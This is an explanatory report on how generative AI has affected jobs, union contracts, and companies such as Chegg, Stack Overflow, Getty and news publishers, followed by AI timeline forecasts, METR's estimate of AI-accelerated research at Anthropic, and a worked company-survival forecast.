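Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, found that chatbots had almost no effect on earnings or hours among workers in 11 highly exposed Danish occupations, including journalists, software developers, accountants and office clerks. About 25,000 people in 7,000 workplaces answered their survey in late 2024. Statistics Denmark linked the answers to monthly tax records of pay and hours, so the researchers could compare chatbot users with similar non-users before and after ChatGPT's release.

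The estimates centre on zero and rule out average effects larger than 2% in either direction by December 2024. The result was the same for workers who used chatbots daily or reported large productivity gains. However, where employers promoted chatbots, about 17% of users had taken on new tasks, such as checking AI output. Chatbot users were also more likely to have changed occupation. Those who did had earnings growth 12 percentage points higher than other workers, but there were too few of them to raise the average.

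Early-career employment in exposed occupations also fell in Denmark, but it fell no more at companies that encouraged chatbot use than at companies that didn't. An American study, *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026), linked AI spending to workforce records for 21,559 firms and found that the heaviest spenders increased employment by roughly 10% and entry-level staff by 12% after adopting AI. Firms that spent little had no significant change. The spending did not necessarily cause the hiring, because growing companies can afford more AI.

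### Why the results differ

Freelancers are the easiest workers to stop using, because a client can just not post the next job and pays no severance. Freelance jobs also tend to be single tasks, such as writing one article, while an employee's job mixes many tasks, not all of which AI can do. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer*, an article about the Hui study, argues that ordinary employment statistics may miss early effects for these reasons. Payroll data should therefore show a change later, and in hiring before dismissals, and the change has appeared in that order.

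Comparing companies that use AI with companies that don't can also miss some of the harm to workers. If a company that uses AI wins customers from a rival, the rival may hire fewer graduates. If companies everywhere expect to need fewer junior staff, users and non-users of AI may both cut hiring. Comparisons between occupations can capture these changes, but they also capture everything else that affects those occupations.

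The dates of the studies explain more of the disagreement. The Danish records stop in December 2024. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*, the US decline in exposed occupations became statistically significant only in 2024 under the strictest controls, and earlier declines probably had other causes. The Danish study therefore covers little of the period when an AI effect is most plausible, and none of the period when AI agents became common. The dashboard's October 2026 update reports that the decline among young workers in exposed jobs had deepened.

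The latest data suggest that AI is one cause of the fall in entry-level hiring since 2024, and that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic boom caused much of the weakness before that. The size of AI's effect is uncertain because of education and the smaller gap in national surveys. There is still little sign of harm to experienced employees. Richardson's *Canaries Dashboard*, using ADP's figures, reports that total employment in highly exposed occupations was 0.1% higher in July 2026 than a year earlier, compared with 1.1% higher in the least exposed.

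Cinema musicians' whole job was a single task, accompanying films, and they lost it. Freelance content writing is the closest match today, and its share of Upwork jobs has recently been shrinking about as fast as cinema musicians' employment did after 1928. For most office workers, AI takes over only parts of the job, and the loss appears as fewer openings for newcomers. AI has not yet produced winners like those Koenig found when television stations opened. On Upwork, at least, the best-regarded workers have lost some of their advantage.

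### What the Hollywood unions obtained

Film and television writers and actors, unlike freelancers on Upwork, have unions that can stop production. The contracts that ended their 2023 strikes contained the first detailed rules on AI in a major creative industry.

Under the Writers Guild's 2023 contract, AI can't count as a writer. A studio may give a writer an AI-generated draft to work from, but it has to disclose that AI generated the draft and can't use it to reduce the writer's pay or credit. Writers may use AI if the studio agrees, but the studio can't require them to. The contract did not settle whether studios may train AI on old scripts, and the guild kept its right to argue that they may not.

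Under the actors' 2023 contract, a studio needs an actor's informed consent to create and use a digital copy of them, and must pay for the days the actor would have worked in person. The studio may also use an entirely synthetic performer, but if that replaces a human actor, it must notify the union, SAG-AFTRA, and bargain over payment.

Both unions reached new agreements in 2026 without a strike. Writers ratified theirs by 4,282 votes to 456 (WGA, 2026). The writers' contract keeps all the AI protections of 2023 (WGA, *2026 MBA Contract Changes FAQ*) and now also requires studios to give the guild written notice if they license writers' work to train AI (Broadcast, *More than 90% of writers' guild vote in favour of new contract*). Notice gives the guild a chance to object or sue, which is weaker than a right to refuse. The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long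 new contract* called the guild's summary of the deal fairly light on AI.

Actors approved their contract in June with 91.42% in favour, according to SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026). Only about 19% of eligible members voted, and union leaders say the contract protects members against synthetic actors, according to *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* (Dalton, 2026). Television animation members ratified separate four-year agreements in October, according to *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New 4-Year TV Animation Contracts* (Ray, 2026).

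Studios can still use AI for planning, visual effects and other work that these two unions don't cover, and they can use synthetic performers once they have bargained. The minimum staffing rules help writers only when a studio commissions a series. Both contracts last four years instead of the usual three, and the writers' runs until May 2030, according to the WGA's summary. AI will probably change more while these terms are in force than it did between the 2023 strikes and the new agreements.

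## What generative AI has done so far to established companies

Chatbots answer questions, so they have done the most damage to companies that people used to go to for answers. Quarterly revenue at Chegg, an American company that sells homework help, has fallen by more than 70% in four years. Programmers have almost stopped posting on Stack Overflow, where they used to ask one another for help. Most other large companies whose work AI can imitate have lost far less, at least in sales.

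### Chegg

In 2022 Chegg made most of its money from students who paid a monthly fee for worked solutions to textbook problems. When the year ended, a month after ChatGPT came out, Chegg had 5.0 million subscribers, 8% more than a year earlier.

The figures below come from Chegg's results for 2022 and 2025 (the latter in Chegg, 2026) and from two news reports, StockStory's *Chegg (NYSE:CHGG) Surprises With Q2 CY2026 Sales But Stock Drops* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Chegg Projects Fourth-Quarter Revenue of $38 Million to $40 Million* (2026).

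| Quarter | Revenue ($ million) | Change on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2022 | 164.7 | −4% |
| Fourth quarter of 2022 | 205.2 | −1% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 72.7 | −49% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 51.9 | −51% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 46.5 | −40% |

Comparing the two third quarters avoids the effect of the school year:

half-life = 4 × ln 2 / ln(164.7 / 46.5) ≈ 2.2 years

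Chegg's revenue has fallen at nearly the same speed as American film sales, which halved about every 2.1 years after 2000. Its homework business is now shrinking faster. Revenue there fell by half, from $60.2 million to $30.0 million, in the year to September 2026.

Chegg's managers blame its decline on AI. They say students can get free answers from chatbots, and those who still search Google often find an AI summary above the link to Chegg. The company sued Google over those summaries in February 2025. Managers of a failing company have an obvious reason to blame something outside it, but the timing supports them, since the number of subscribers was still growing when ChatGPT appeared.

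Chegg owned a catalogue of millions of solutions that it had paid experts to write. The catalogue gave it little protection because a student wants a correct answer and doesn't mind who wrote it, whereas a listener who wants a particular song won't accept a different one.

Like Kodak, Chegg has tried to move into another business. In February 2026 its chief executive, Dan Rosensweig, told investors to expect double-digit growth from courses in languages and workplace skills. In the third quarter, revenue from those courses was 6% lower than a year earlier. Chegg has cut costs heavily and no longer has convertible debt, but it forecasts revenue of $38 million to $40 million for the last quarter of 2026, less than a fifth of its revenue in the same quarter of 2022. It still trades as its own company, so it would pass a survival check today, as Kodak did in 2014.

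Other online education companies have not collapsed. Coursera's revenue rose 94% to $377 million in the third quarter of 2026, but this was because it had merged with a rival, Udemy, and its executives admitted that consumer demand was weaker than they wanted (Edgeman, 2026, *Coursera Q3 Earnings Call Highlights*). Coursera's certificates carry the names of universities and employers, which a chatbot can't supply.

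### Stack Overflow

Stack Overflow counts questions in a public database, so its decline is unusually easy to measure. Cornelißen (2026), in *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat*, gives these monthly totals:

| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 (ChatGPT released) | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

The number of questions had nearly halved from its peak before ChatGPT, which implies a half-life of 9.4 years. Since November 2022, the half-life has been about seven months.

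Many programmers blame Stack Overflow itself for its decline, because its volunteer moderators were quick to close questions and often rude to beginners. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) cites a sample of 968 posts by new users, of which 49% met an obstacle such as being closed or getting no reply. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead* (2025) reports that the decline sped up in June 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT was released.

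Those earlier problems can explain only a small part of the collapse. Between 2020 and 2022 the yearly number of questions fell from 1.86 million to 1.34 million, a half-life of 4.2 years. If that faster rate had continued, programmers would have asked about 58,000 in September 2026.

The database leaves out deleted questions, and its monthly totals depend on the query date. One query found 1,076 questions for June 2026 and a later one found 1,705. Errors of that size matter little when the fall is a hundredfold. The totals cover only new questions, and many people may still read the old answers.

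Novel questions have nearly disappeared from Stack Overflow, although they held up better than common ones at first. Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders* describes research by Neha Sharma and Simin Li, who found that the early losses were mostly among common questions. Seven months after ChatGPT's release, novel questions made up 40.9% of posts, the highest share between 2020 and 2023. In an average month of 2023, that share would have been about 27,000 questions. The site now gets fewer than 1,000 questions a month in total, so the number of novel ones has fallen by at least 96%.

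Stack Overflow's business is healthier than its forum. A company post from October 2026, quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), cites a product that organises businesses' internal knowledge and the use of the site's answers in training AI. The company signed agreements with Google and OpenAI in 2024. But its contributors' posts carry a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone reuse them on certain conditions, which weakens its bargaining position. PPC Land makes the same point and adds that the archive increasingly describes older programming tools. The investment group Prosus paid $1.8 billion for the company in 2021.

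### How these declines compare with film and CDs

| Product | Period | Half-life |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow questions | November 2022 to September 2026 | 7 months |
| Chegg's homework business, revenue | Year to September 2026 | 1 year |
| Rolls of film, United States | 2000 to 2011 | 2.1 years |
| Chegg, total revenue | 2022 to 2026 | 2.2 years |
| CD revenue, United States | 2000 to 2024 | 5.2 years |
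| CD revenue in its steepest stretch | 2004 to 2010 | 3.4 years |

The comparison makes the old products look a little more durable than they were. Film and CDs were whole markets, while Chegg is a single company that can lose customers to rivals as well as to a new technology. Asking a question on Stack Overflow was also free, so programmers could stop without cancelling anything or buying new equipment. Chegg's total revenue is the fairest comparison, and it has fallen about as fast as film and more than twice as fast as the CD.

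### Pictures and translations

Getty Images has held up better than Chegg, even though image generators can make an ordinary picture of a sunset or a handshake in seconds. Its revenue was $926 million in 2022 and $939 million in 2024, a small fall after inflation. Revenue at its main rival, Shutterstock, grew over the same two years, partly because Shutterstock bought other companies.

The stock photo agencies Getty and Shutterstock took different approaches to AI. Getty banned AI-generated uploads in 2022 and a year later launched its own generator, trained only on pictures it had the right to use. It also sued Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion, but London's High Court rejected most of its case in November 2025. Shutterstock sold AI developers access to its library and earned $104 million that way in 2023.

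Both agencies still offer things that customers can't get from a generator. News organisations need photographs of real events, and advertisers want legal protection in case somebody claims to own a picture. Even so, the two companies acted as if they were under threat, agreeing in January 2025 to merge in a deal worth about $3.7 billion. Britain's competition regulator opened an in-depth inquiry into the merger that November.

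Translation fits the theory of complementary assets worst. Software has translated text well for years, and translators' employment and pay have suffered. But revenue at RWS, a large British translation company, fell only from £749 million in its 2022 financial year to about £690 million in 2025, a rate at which it would take about 25 years to halve. RWS sells machine translation itself and has long contracts with businesses that need somebody to take responsibility for translations of patents and medical documents. It can also use AI to do the same work with fewer translators. So a company can survive the automation of its main product if it keeps its customers and the workers being replaced are its own.

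### News sites and search summaries

Generative AI threatens publishers indirectly. They earn most of their money from advertisements beside their articles, and many of their readers arrive through Google, which now often answers a search with a summary at the top of the page, called an AI Overview.

The best evidence on how AI summaries in search results affect other websites is a randomised experiment, described by PPC Land, with 1,065 people using Chrome on desktop computers. When a summary appeared, it cut clicks to other websites by 39.8% and raised the number of searches that ended without any click by 34.5%. People did not rate their searches any better with the summaries. Ahrefs estimated a larger loss of 58% for the top-ranking pages, but it compared pages with and without summaries, which may differ in other ways.

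A publisher's total traffic falls by much less than 39.8%, because readers also arrive directly and many searches bring up no summary. If a site gets half its visits from search and Google shows summaries for half of those searches, it would lose about 10% of its visits.

Actual losses are close to that. Teads, an advertising company, told investors that page views across the sites it works with fell 10% to 15% in the third quarter of 2025, and that higher advertising rates did not make up for the loss. If that fall was measured from a year earlier, the half-life of page views is between four and seven years, roughly that of the CD. Some sites have lost far more, including a Berlin relocation guide whose traffic fell 75%. Health and education sites seem to have lost more than news sites.

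Bauer Media announced in April 2026 that it would close its German digital subsidiary, cutting 160 jobs, and gave the summaries as one of three reasons. Google disputes much of this research and says the remaining clicks are more valuable. Even if so, the income of a site that earns money per page view still depends on the number of views.

Publishers with loyal subscribers depend less on Google. The New York Times passed 12 million subscribers in 2025, and its games and recipes give people reasons to visit besides looking up facts.

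### Share prices

Many companies lost a large part of their market value in 2026 while their sales were still growing. In early February, days after Anthropic released tools for legal and other office work, shares in Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, fell about 16% in a day, and shares in RELX, which owns the rival LexisNexis, fell about 14%. Underlying sales at both companies had grown by about 7% in 2025. Adobe, which makes Photoshop, increased its revenue by 11% in its 2025 financial year, but its shares fell by about a fifth in calendar 2025 and fell further in early 2026.

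A share price is a forecast of profits for many years ahead, so a modest change in expectations can move it a long way. A simple formula for the value of a company whose profits grow steadily is:

value = next year's profit / (r − g)

Here r is the yearly return that investors demand and g is the growth rate of profits. With r at 8% and g at 4%, the company is worth 25 times its profit. If investors come to expect growth of 3%, its value falls by 20%, to 20 times its profit, even though it has lost no customers.

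The falls in share prices in February therefore show that investors became more worried about AI. They may be right, but the falls don't belong in a table of half-lives with film and CDs. Investors sometimes correctly expect a decline before revenue has fallen much. Chegg's shares lost almost half their value in one day in May 2023, when its revenue had barely begun to fall.

AI's effect on advertising agencies is harder to judge, because some have lost sales too. WPP's revenue, excluding costs it passes on to clients, fell by more than 5% in 2025 on a like-for-like basis, and the company dropped out of the FTSE 100 that December. But its French rival Publicis grew by more than 5%, even though AI can partly replace the work both companies do. WPP had lost several big clients, which probably explains more of the difference than AI does.

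### Companies that own what AI developers want

The record labels have handled AI music much as they handled Spotify. In June 2024, Universal, Sony and Warner sued Suno and Udio, which generate songs from written requests. Universal settled with Udio in October 2025, and Warner settled with both services the following month. Udio stopped letting users download their songs, and Suno agreed to replace its models with licensed ones. Universal and Sony were still suing Suno at the end of 2025.

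The labels are in a weaker position than they were with Spotify, which could not launch without their songs. Suno already had a popular service when Warner settled, and its users want new songs instead of particular existing ones. The labels' power depends on the courts finding that developers need permission to train on recordings. If the courts find otherwise, the labels' catalogues may protect them from AI no better than Chegg's solutions protected Chegg.

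Film studios have also sued AI companies and licensed characters to them. Disney and Universal sued the image generator Midjourney in June 2025, and Warner Bros. Discovery followed in September, because users could produce pictures of the studios' characters. In December Disney agreed to license more than 200 characters to OpenAI's video generator, Sora, and to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. Three months later OpenAI announced it was closing Sora, which ended the arrangement. Disney could afford to lose the deal, but a smaller company that had counted on the income would have been in difficulty.

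News companies have had steadier offers, though the sums are small relative to their revenue. News Corp's 2024 agreement with OpenAI was reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years, or about half a percent of its revenue each year. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 and licensed its work to Amazon in 2025, reportedly for $20 million to $25 million a year, under 1% of its revenue. Reddit, whose users' discussions are valuable for training AI, earned $36 million from data licensing and $549 million from advertising in one quarter, according to PPC Land.

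In the largest known payment, Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay authors and book publishers $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, because it had downloaded pirated copies. The judge had already ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, so a developer that buys one copy of each book might owe authors nothing more.

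## Forecasts of AI disruption checked against the historical record

Investors who sold shares in Thomson Reuters and Adobe in early 2026 were betting on what AI would do to those companies. Most of the best-known published forecasts instead give dates for what AI will be able to do, and a few predict job losses. The five past media transitions can show how much usually happens between a technology gaining a new ability and a company failing, but they can't show whether the forecast dates are right.

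### What the forecasters expect

The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, a group known for its scenario *AI 2027*. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development substantially. They mean that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

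The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the institute asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually accurate forecasting records) about AI that could outperform a strong professional (at the 90th percentile) on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. Assuming this happens, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, and experts gave a 25% chance of it by 2039. Multiplied by the 80% chance, the experts' forecasts come to roughly 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050.

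The two groups are forecasting similar abilities, so differences in definition explain little of the 20-year gap. The expert panel underestimated the pace of progress. In the spring, its median member expected AI to be able to do software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with 80% success, by the end of 2026. A model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed. The AI Futures Project overestimated the pace. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that AI had progressed in 2025 at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later revised to 75%.

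Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the best-known forecast about jobs. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), he warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise American unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. He gave no probability, and the five-year period runs until May 2030. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* that he was changing his account by May 2026. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, had found no material rise in unemployment due to AI.

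Losing half of entry-level jobs is unlikely by itself to raise unemployment to the 10–20% in Amodei's warning. In the ADP payroll records, people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI held roughly 4% of all jobs, so losing half of those would remove about 2% of jobs. Some beginners are older than 25, but reaching 10–20% unemployment would still require heavy losses among experienced workers, and there has been little sign of those.

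Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (not the Kapoor who worked with Adner) expect slower change. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, they argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity and the internet did. They present this as their median outcome and give no probabilities. Their argument is more about how much AI is used than about what it can do, so in principle they and the AI Futures Project could both be right. AI might be able to do all office work in 2028 but be doing only a small part of it in 2035.

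None of these forecasters predicts how many established companies will fail. A new ability can ruin a company only if someone turns it into a product, customers adopt that product, and they stop paying for the old one. In 1978, Kodak's forecasters were about right on the first two steps, but the company still went bankrupt.

### Reasons to expect the same pattern

Companies take a long time to reorganise around a new technology. Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is electric power, which, according to the economist Paul David, barely showed in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station. Factories saved little by replacing a steam engine with an electric motor, and the gains came when owners rebuilt them around production lines and changed how they hired and trained people. Narayanan and Kapoor expect something similar with AI because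 much of what an organisation knows is unwritten, and each one has to work out for itself how to use the new tools. Americans now use generative AI in only about 6% of their working hours, which fits this forecast.

The best reply is that a company that starts with AI agents can skip the reorganisation and take customers from one that is still planning it. Existing companies can also move quickly when few people have to agree, as the Hollywood studios did in 1928. If agents become good enough to work from the same instructions and files as an employee, employers will have less to change.

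Owners of scarce assets can bargain when customers want a particular thing, as the record labels did when they took 18% of Spotify. Companies like Chegg, whose customers would accept any correct answer, lack that leverage. Even the labels' position now depends on whether courts make AI developers pay for training material.

Cheaper work can also increase demand, an effect economists call the Jevons paradox. Suppose AI halves the time an accountant needs for a tax return. Accountants will have more work in total only if clients buy more than twice as many returns. That seems unlikely, but growth on that scale seems quite possible for software or legal advice. Extra demand may still not protect workers if the technology can meet it without them. Cinema attendance rose sharply while sound film was putting theatre musicians out of work, and the recorded scores served the extra audience too. Narayanan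 and Kapoor think people will move to work that AI can't yet do, including supervising AI and specifying what it should produce. If the AI Futures Project is right about 2027 and 2028, there may be little office work of that kind left.

### Reasons to expect something different

Some critics think past technologies are the wrong comparison for AI. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, suggests that their essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may well be so, but it doesn't make the essay wrong. Four differences between AI and earlier media technologies matter more than why the essay is popular.

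**AI affects many occupations at once.** The cinema pianist who hoped to become a translator after the talkies arrived would today be entering a trade that AI has already damaged. Flash developers adjusted easily because other programming work was growing, but AI now does much of that work too. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the effects will reach different sectors at different times, and that most jobs include parts that are hard to automate. A lorry driver, for example, also inspects the vehicle, secures the load and deals with paperwork. The evidence so far supports them, since experienced office workers have lost little. If the effects do arrive together, though, companies will tend to fail or survive together, as they did in the Depression, and an average survival rate will poorly predict how any group of them fares.

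**AI improves while it spreads.** The best agent's score on the Remote Labor Index, which tests agents on freelance projects, rose about sixteenfold in just over a year. Digital cameras also improved as they spread, but over decades. Narayanan and Kapoor object that benchmarks favour work that is easy to score, such as the bar exam, and that this work is the least like what professionals do all day. The objection applies less to this index because its projects were real jobs and people judged the results. Still, the briefs were fixed and nobody had to deal with a client.

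**Anyone can buy AI.** Incumbents and newcomers use the same models, so AI alone gives neither a lasting advantage. Western Electric likewise sold its sound system to any large studio that would sign a contract. The studios stayed in business, but many theater musicians lost their jobs. A tool that incumbents can buy probably protects companies more than employees. The exception is a company whose customers can use the tool themselves. A small business that makes its own logo with an image generator doesn't need a design agency, however well the agency uses AI.

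**AI may speed up its own development.** No earlier medium did this. A better film projector did not help anyone invent the next one.

### METR's estimate of faster progress

The most direct evidence on self-improvement comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3.

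Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of an index combining many benchmarks have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Outsiders therefore can't check how METR reached the 80%.

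A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger gain for each researcher. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's figure. Models improve partly because developers train them with more computing power and partly because researchers find better methods. If only the methods have sped up, they must be improving two to three times as fast as before. Finding methods in turn takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally:

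rate of discovery = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

If computing power stays on its earlier trend, discovering methods two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra estimates that the necessary gain is now about tenfold. Anthropic's staff had informally estimated about twelvefold. If each gain keeps speeding up the next, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within a year.

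Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the assumption about computing power. A company whose researchers suddenly produce more ideas has good reason to buy more computing power to test them, and the added computing power explains some of the progress. Allowing for it cuts AI's share of the speed-up to less than half. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR was confident that growth in computing power used for training did not explain the acceleration, but Tadepalli's point concerns computing power used for research.

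This dispute affects the forecast for 2027 because Lifland and colleagues call METR's report their biggest single source. They take it to mean that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast. If AI accounts for less than half of a 1.9-fold speed-up, its contribution alone would make progress less than 1.45 times as fast. Models are improving just as quickly either way, but the pace is less likely to keep rising if Anthropic has to keep buying computing power to sustain it. Davidson (2026) takes a similar middle position in *Updates from METR report*. He now expects AI to automate AI research sooner than he did before, but he is less sure that progress will then accelerate rapidly, because a shortage of computing power could still slow it.

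Narayanan and Kapoor wrote before METR's study but had already answered findings like it. They say that their argument applies "even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up", because AI affects the economy only when people put it to use. For companies and jobs, this is the best reply, because METR's estimate makes early dates for AI's abilities more believable but is much weaker evidence of how soon a hospital or an insurer will rely on them. The reply would fail if AI became able to do most of the work of putting itself to use.

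### A worked forecast

The record can still give a starting point for a forecast about a single company. In the example below, the question is whether a hypothetical company that led its trade in 2022 will still be independent in 2032.

In the five media transitions about 70% of leading companies were independent after ten years. Now suppose that this company has no complementary asset, so that customers have no reason to stay once AI can do what it sells. That should lower the estimate, and the convenient way to lower it is to convert the chance into odds, halve them and convert back:

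odds = 0.70 / 0.30 ≈ 2.33

halved odds ≈ 1.17

chance = 1.17 / (1 + 1.17) ≈ 54%

Halving the odds is a judgement, but the record gives it some support. Of the ten shops and cable or satellite companies in the music and streaming tables, five were independent after ten years, which gives odds of 1 to 1, compared with 2.2 to 1 for all 48 companies. Ten is a small sample. Some of the ten also had a complementary asset, such as Comcast's broadband wires, so a company without one might deserve a larger cut.

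The starting figure matters at least as much as the cut:

| Reference class | Starting chance | After halving the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Five media transitions, counting takeovers as survival | 90% | 82% |
| Largest British companies | 82% | 69% |
| Five media transitions | 70% | 54% |
| Streaming transition only | 64% | 47% |
| Listed North American companies | 50% | 33% |
| Five makers of photographic film, counting bankruptcy or leaving film as failure (13 years) | 20% | 11% |

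The first and last rows use other definitions of survival, and the last covers a longer period. Even among the four comparable rows, the figures range from 33% to 69%. For a large company, the British and media figures are the most sensible starting points. The film makers are a better match for a company that sells a single product AI can fully replace, but choosing that row means assuming most of the answer in advance.

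The forecasts of AI's abilities can enter as a second step. Suppose that AI able to do all office work would cut the company's chance to 25%, a figure invented for the purpose. If q is the probability that such AI arrives in time to matter, then:

chance = (1 − q) × 54% + q × 25%

If q is between 35% and 65%, as the AI Futures Project estimates, the company's chance is between 35% and 44%. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives 20%, but for the period to 2039, which implies a q below 20% and a chance between 48% and 54%. Narayanan and Kapoor would presumably leave the chance near 54% whatever q is, because they expect companies to adopt even very capable AI slowly. Their disagreement with the AI Futures Project is therefore about the 25%, and no past transition offers evidence on that figure.

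### What four quiet years are worth

Most large companies whose work AI can imitate are still growing, or shrinking only slowly, and AI has not noticeably raised American unemployment. The historical record suggests that this is only weak evidence that the damage will be limited.

Generative AI is four years past its start year. Of the 19 media companies that had lost their independence by the 15-year check, at least 11 were still independent and out of bankruptcy after four years. Blockbuster was already bankrupt by then, but Tower Records, EMI and Time Warner Cable were not. Of all 48 companies, 60% were independent after 15 years, compared with about 70% of those that had come through the first four. If a company has come through the first four years of generative AI, the estimated chance that it will be independent after 15 years should therefore rise by about ten percentage points.

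Early job figures could be just as misleading. In August 1928 the musicians' union estimated that sound film had eliminated a few hundred jobs, but within three years about half of its theatre musicians were out of work. Unemployment is an especially slow indicator of AI's effects because companies have so far responded by hiring fewer beginners, who make up a small part of the workforce. McCrory's finding is what we would expect in 2026 if Amodei was wrong, but also if the disruption he predicted comes late in his five-year period.

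Early stability can also last. Established banks had a quiet first few years with the internet and went on to prosper. Nobody could have told them apart from Kodak by early results alone, since Kodak's film was still selling well in 1999. The outcomes differed because of what customers still needed from each company once the new technology worked.

A company that waits for sales to fall before responding can lose much of its business, because in several of these transitions the decline was slow at first and then steep. British cinemas lost customers so quickly after 1955 that an owner who took three years to respond would have lost about 40% of the audience.
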